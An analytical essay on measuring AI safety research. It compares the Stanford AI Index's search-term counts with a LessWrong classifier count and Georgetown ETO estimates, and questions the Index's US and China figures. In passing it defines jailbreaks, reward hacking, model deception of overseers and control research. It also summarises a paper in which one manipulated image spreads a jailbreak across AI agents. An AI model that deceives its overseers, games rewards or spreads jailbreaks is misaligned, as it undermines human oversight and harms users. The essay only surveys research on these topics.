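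In its broad sense, "AI safety" covers any work to stop AI systems from causing harm by accident or misuse, including crashes by self-driving cars. Many researchers use the term more narrowly for work on the dangers of highly capable models, which might pursue goals their developers never intended, deceive the people overseeing them, or help someone build a weapon. Much of this narrower work is called alignment.

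### What the search terms miss and wrongly catch

The Index's 15 terms for security and safety include "attacks", "security" and "fraud detection", but not "alignment", "deception", "jailbreak" (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions) or "reward hacking" (earning a high score without doing the intended task). A paper on one of these missing topics gets into the category only if it also contains a listed term, most likely "safety".

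The list also brings in papers that have little to do with making AI safe. "Fraud detection", "threat detection" and "forensic analysis" usually mean using AI to catch criminals or hackers. Reuel defines the category as protecting AI systems and limiting the harm they do, so a careful checker would remove most of these papers.

Even the safety research that Reuel features in the 2025 chapter often has titles without the listed terms. A title search would find only one of the four studies described in the featured research on safety and the special section on AI agents, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. It would miss *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, because the list has "adversarial learning" and "adversarial attack" but not "adversarial training".

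### Five real papers

A search that covers abstracts does better, as five papers from recent conferences illustrate. They are examples, not a random sample.

- **Alignment:** Burns and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained strong language models on labels from weaker ones. This stands in for a future in which people have to supervise models more capable than themselves.
- **Jailbreaks:** Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, showed that a single manipulated image could spread a jailbreak through a large group of AI agents.
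- **Adversarial images:** Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, made models that process images and text harder to fool with tiny changes to an image.
- **Safe driving:** Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeAuto*, built traffic rules into a driving model.
- **Interpretability:** Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, broke down a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand.

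None of the five titles contains a listed term.

| Paper | Conference | Listed terms in the abstract | Probable label |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | ICML 2024 | None | Not counted |
| *Agent Smith* | ICML 2024 | safety | Security and safety |
| *Robust CLIP* | ICML 2024 | attacks | Security and safety |
| *SafeAuto* | ICML 2025 | safety | Security and safety |
| *Sparse Autoencoders* | ICLR 2024 | interpretability, transparency | Transparency and explainability |

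Checking the search results can remove papers from the count but can't add ones the search missed. A search of only titles and abstracts would miss *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, although it is about aligning models that surpass humans. A search of full texts would probably find it, since most alignment papers use the word "safety" somewhere.

The Index's 2025 definition includes safety-critical systems, and a self-driving car is one, so a checker would have no reason to remove *SafeAuto*. Someone who wants to know how much research addresses the dangers of advanced AI would leave the paper out because they disagree with that definition.

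The interpretability paper is in the yearly total but not in the security and safety figure, even though many safety researchers study interpretability in the hope of detecting dangerous goals or deception inside a model. Interpretability is the largest of the 17 subfields in *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, with 657 of 2,328 papers.

### What the choice of conferences leaves out

The six conferences don't include the main ones for language research (such as ACL and EMNLP), computer vision (CVPR and ICCV) or computer security (the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy and USENIX Security). All of these publish work on jailbreaks and adversarial images. Reuel's warning that the privacy figures are probably too low should apply to the security figures too, since the IEEE symposium also publishes papers on attacks against AI systems.

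The Index's own chapter draws on work that its count leaves out. One highlight of the 2026 edition is a study of whether language models can tell belief from knowledge, which Stanford HAI cites as an article in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* rather than a conference paper.

Much AI safety research appears only in preprints, reports by AI companies, and posts on forums such as LessWrong, not at conferences. The forum post *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* acknowledges this as an important limitation of its count. From 2019 to 2026, it found only nine papers on control (limiting the harm a model could do even if it were working against its developers) and five on model organisms (models that researchers deliberately give a flaw so they can study it).

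In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI acknowledges that the six conferences don't represent all responsible-AI research, but argues that they provide "a consistent basis for tracking publication trends over time". That defense is reasonable if the counts capture about the same share of the research each year. Keeping the conferences and search terms fixed doesn't guarantee this. If more safety researchers write about alignment and jailbreaks without using the older vocabulary of attacks and security, the same terms will find a shrinking share of their work.

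### An independent count at three of the conferences

The LessWrong project covers every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted the papers into four classes based on their titles and abstracts. The safety class covers work on misalignment and the risks of the most advanced ("frontier") models. A second class covers fairness, and a third covers truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI.

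| Year | AI safety papers | All accepted papers | AI safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

In these figures, AI safety's share of papers quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, while in the Index the share for responsible AI as a whole stayed flat or fell at most of the large conferences. Both can be right if safety grew while other responsible-AI topics shrank, or if the Index leaves out much of the new safety work.

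The Index's count almost certainly misses some AI safety work. For 2025, it lists 641 security and safety papers at all six conferences, fewer than the 744 AI safety papers that the other count found at just three. At least 103 of the 744 therefore lack the Index's security and safety label. All of those could be interpretability papers, which the Index puts under transparency.

They probably can't account for the whole gap, though. The Index's shares imply about 953 responsible-AI papers at the three conferences in 2025. If those included all 744 safety papers, only 209 would be on other topics. That seems low, since NeurIPS alone had 154 privacy and fairness labels in 2024.

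Growth looks slower in the Index partly because it started from a much higher count. For 2019, the Index includes 162 security and safety papers, while the LessWrong project found nine AI safety papers. Papers on fooling image classifiers were already common then, and the word "attacks" is enough to make them candidates for the Index's category. The LessWrong classifier evidently counts few of them as research on frontier models or misalignment.

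The LessWrong count relies on a classifier, but the post reports no test of it against human judgments and describes the boundary with neighboring topics as fuzzy. The second-largest subfield in the count is alignment training, with 457 papers, and methods for aligning a model with people's preferences can also be used just to make a chatbot more helpful. But the project has published its code, its prompt and the classifier's reasoning for each paper, so anyone can look for mistakes.

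Most of the growth comes from outside specialist safety organizations. In 2019, five of the nine papers were linked to a safety organization or funder on the project's list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers the project could retrieve were. Mainstream researchers may have taken up the subject, or more of them may now describe ordinary work in the language of safety.

### A much broader count

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, covers much more than conference papers. ETO's *How we define AI safety* defines the field as research on making sure that AI systems do their intended job in the real world with minimal harmful side effects. This includes alignment, robustness, explainability, bias, and monitoring and control. It excludes most research on privacy-preserving machine learning and the use of AI to solve other safety problems, such as detecting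 intruders on a computer network.

To find these articles, staff at Georgetown's CSET first labeled a sample by hand. ETO then wrote simple rules, many based on keywords, and kept the rules with a precision of at least 74 percent. It used these rules to label a larger set of articles, trained a classifier on those labels, and ran the classifier on all the English-language AI articles in its database. ETO warns that the results are estimates and that its definition is deliberately broad.

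ETO's *AI safety* has the latest data, which covers 2019 to 2024. It reports 11,829 articles with an American author, or 21 percent of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles overall. The Index's six-conference count has 4,428 responsible-AI papers for those years, so it could include at most 8 percent of the articles that ETO counts.

AI safety is still a small part of AI research on this measure. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* counts nearly 200,000 articles on AI and medicine, or roughly 10 percent of English-language AI research. That implies about two million AI articles, of which about 3 percent are on AI safety. The last share ETO published was about 2 percent, in *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covers 2018 to 2023. Over that period, the yearly number of safety articles grew by 312 percent, or 33 percent a year, which is close to the growth of the six-conference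 count.

| | Index, security and safety | LessWrong count | ETO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publications | Six conferences | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | English-language AI articles |
| Selection | Search terms, then a check | Language model reads every title and abstract | Trained classifier |
| Interpretability | Under transparency | Included | Included |
| Fairness and bias | Separate category | Separate class | Bias included |
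| Size | 641 in 2025 | 744 in 2025 | About 56,000 in 2019–2024 |
| Recent growth | 23% in 2025 | 101% in 2025 | 312% from 2018 to 2023 |

From 2019 to 2024, ETO classified 3 percent of papers as AI safety, and the LessWrong project classified 1.9 percent. ETO's higher share is consistent with its broader definition. The LessWrong project's 6.1 percent is for 2025 alone, so it isn't directly comparable with ETO's figure. Neither count is the correct one, but the LessWrong definition fits work on the dangers of advanced AI much better than the other two.

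### Which country publishes the most?

Two editions of the Index give country figures for the same 2024 papers, and comparing them raises doubts about the Index's reliability. Dashes mark figures that the 2026 edition doesn't include.

| | 2024 (2025 edition) | 2024 (2026 edition) | 2025 (2026 edition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 669 | 788 | 394 |
| China | 268 | 322 | 812 |
| Singapore | 39 | – | 112 |
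| United Kingdom | 67 | – | 103 |
| Hong Kong | 46 | – | 98 |
| Germany | 80 | – | 68 |
| Canada | 55 | – | 54 |
| All papers | 1,278 | 1,278 | 1,521 |

The revision raised the American figure for 2024 by 18 percent and the Chinese figure by 20 percent. The similar increases are consistent with a new rule for counting papers with authors in several countries, but Stanford HAI doesn't explain in its appendix how it assigns papers to countries.

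If the revised figures for 2024 follow the same counting rule as those for 2025, a change of rule doesn't explain the reversal in 2025. The US count fell by half in a year, while China's rose by 490. If each paper counts once for every country with an author on it, the number of papers without a Chinese author fell from 956 to 709. Meanwhile, the three largest conferences with available figures accepted 38 percent more papers.

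Stanford HAI calls the reversal "sharp" but consistent with China's lead in AI publications and citations overall. That lead could explain why China publishes a lot of responsible-AI research, but not why American output would suddenly halve.

Other sources do suggest that China has been catching up. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) reports an average of nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety in the six months before its release in May 2024, and a substantial increase in their quality and relevance. According to ETO, the yearly number of AI safety articles grew by 365 percent in China and 66 percent in the United States from 2019 to 2024. If both grew at steady rates, American researchers published about 2,500 of these articles in 2024 and Chinese researchers about 2,100. One more year at the same rates would put China ahead by about 2,900 to 2,800, which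 is much narrower than the two-to-one lead in the Index.

The 2025 figures look more like a broad shift toward Asia, or a change in method that favored papers from there, than an accidental swap of the figures for the United States and China. A swap would be a simpler explanation, since reversing it would give both countries unremarkable increases, from 788 papers to 812 for the United States and from 322 to 394 for China. But it would not explain why Singapore and Hong Kong also more than doubled their figures, or why Germany and Canada had slightly fewer papers than in the 2025 edition.

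The switch to a language model for most of the checking could have changed which papers passed, but it would have had to replace hundreds of American papers with Chinese ones. A change in the source of authors' affiliations seems more likely to have had such a large effect. Something similar probably happened at ETO. Its figures for 2018 to 2023 show that 30 percent of about 45,000 safety articles, or roughly 13,500, had an American author. The newer figure is lower, at 11,829, even though it replaces 2018 with 2024, when there was far more research. ETO announced more accurate data on authors' affiliations with that update.

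China may well have overtaken the United States in 2025, but the Index's figures are weak evidence that it did, and even weaker evidence of a two-to-one lead. A list of the counted papers with their authors' countries would settle the question.
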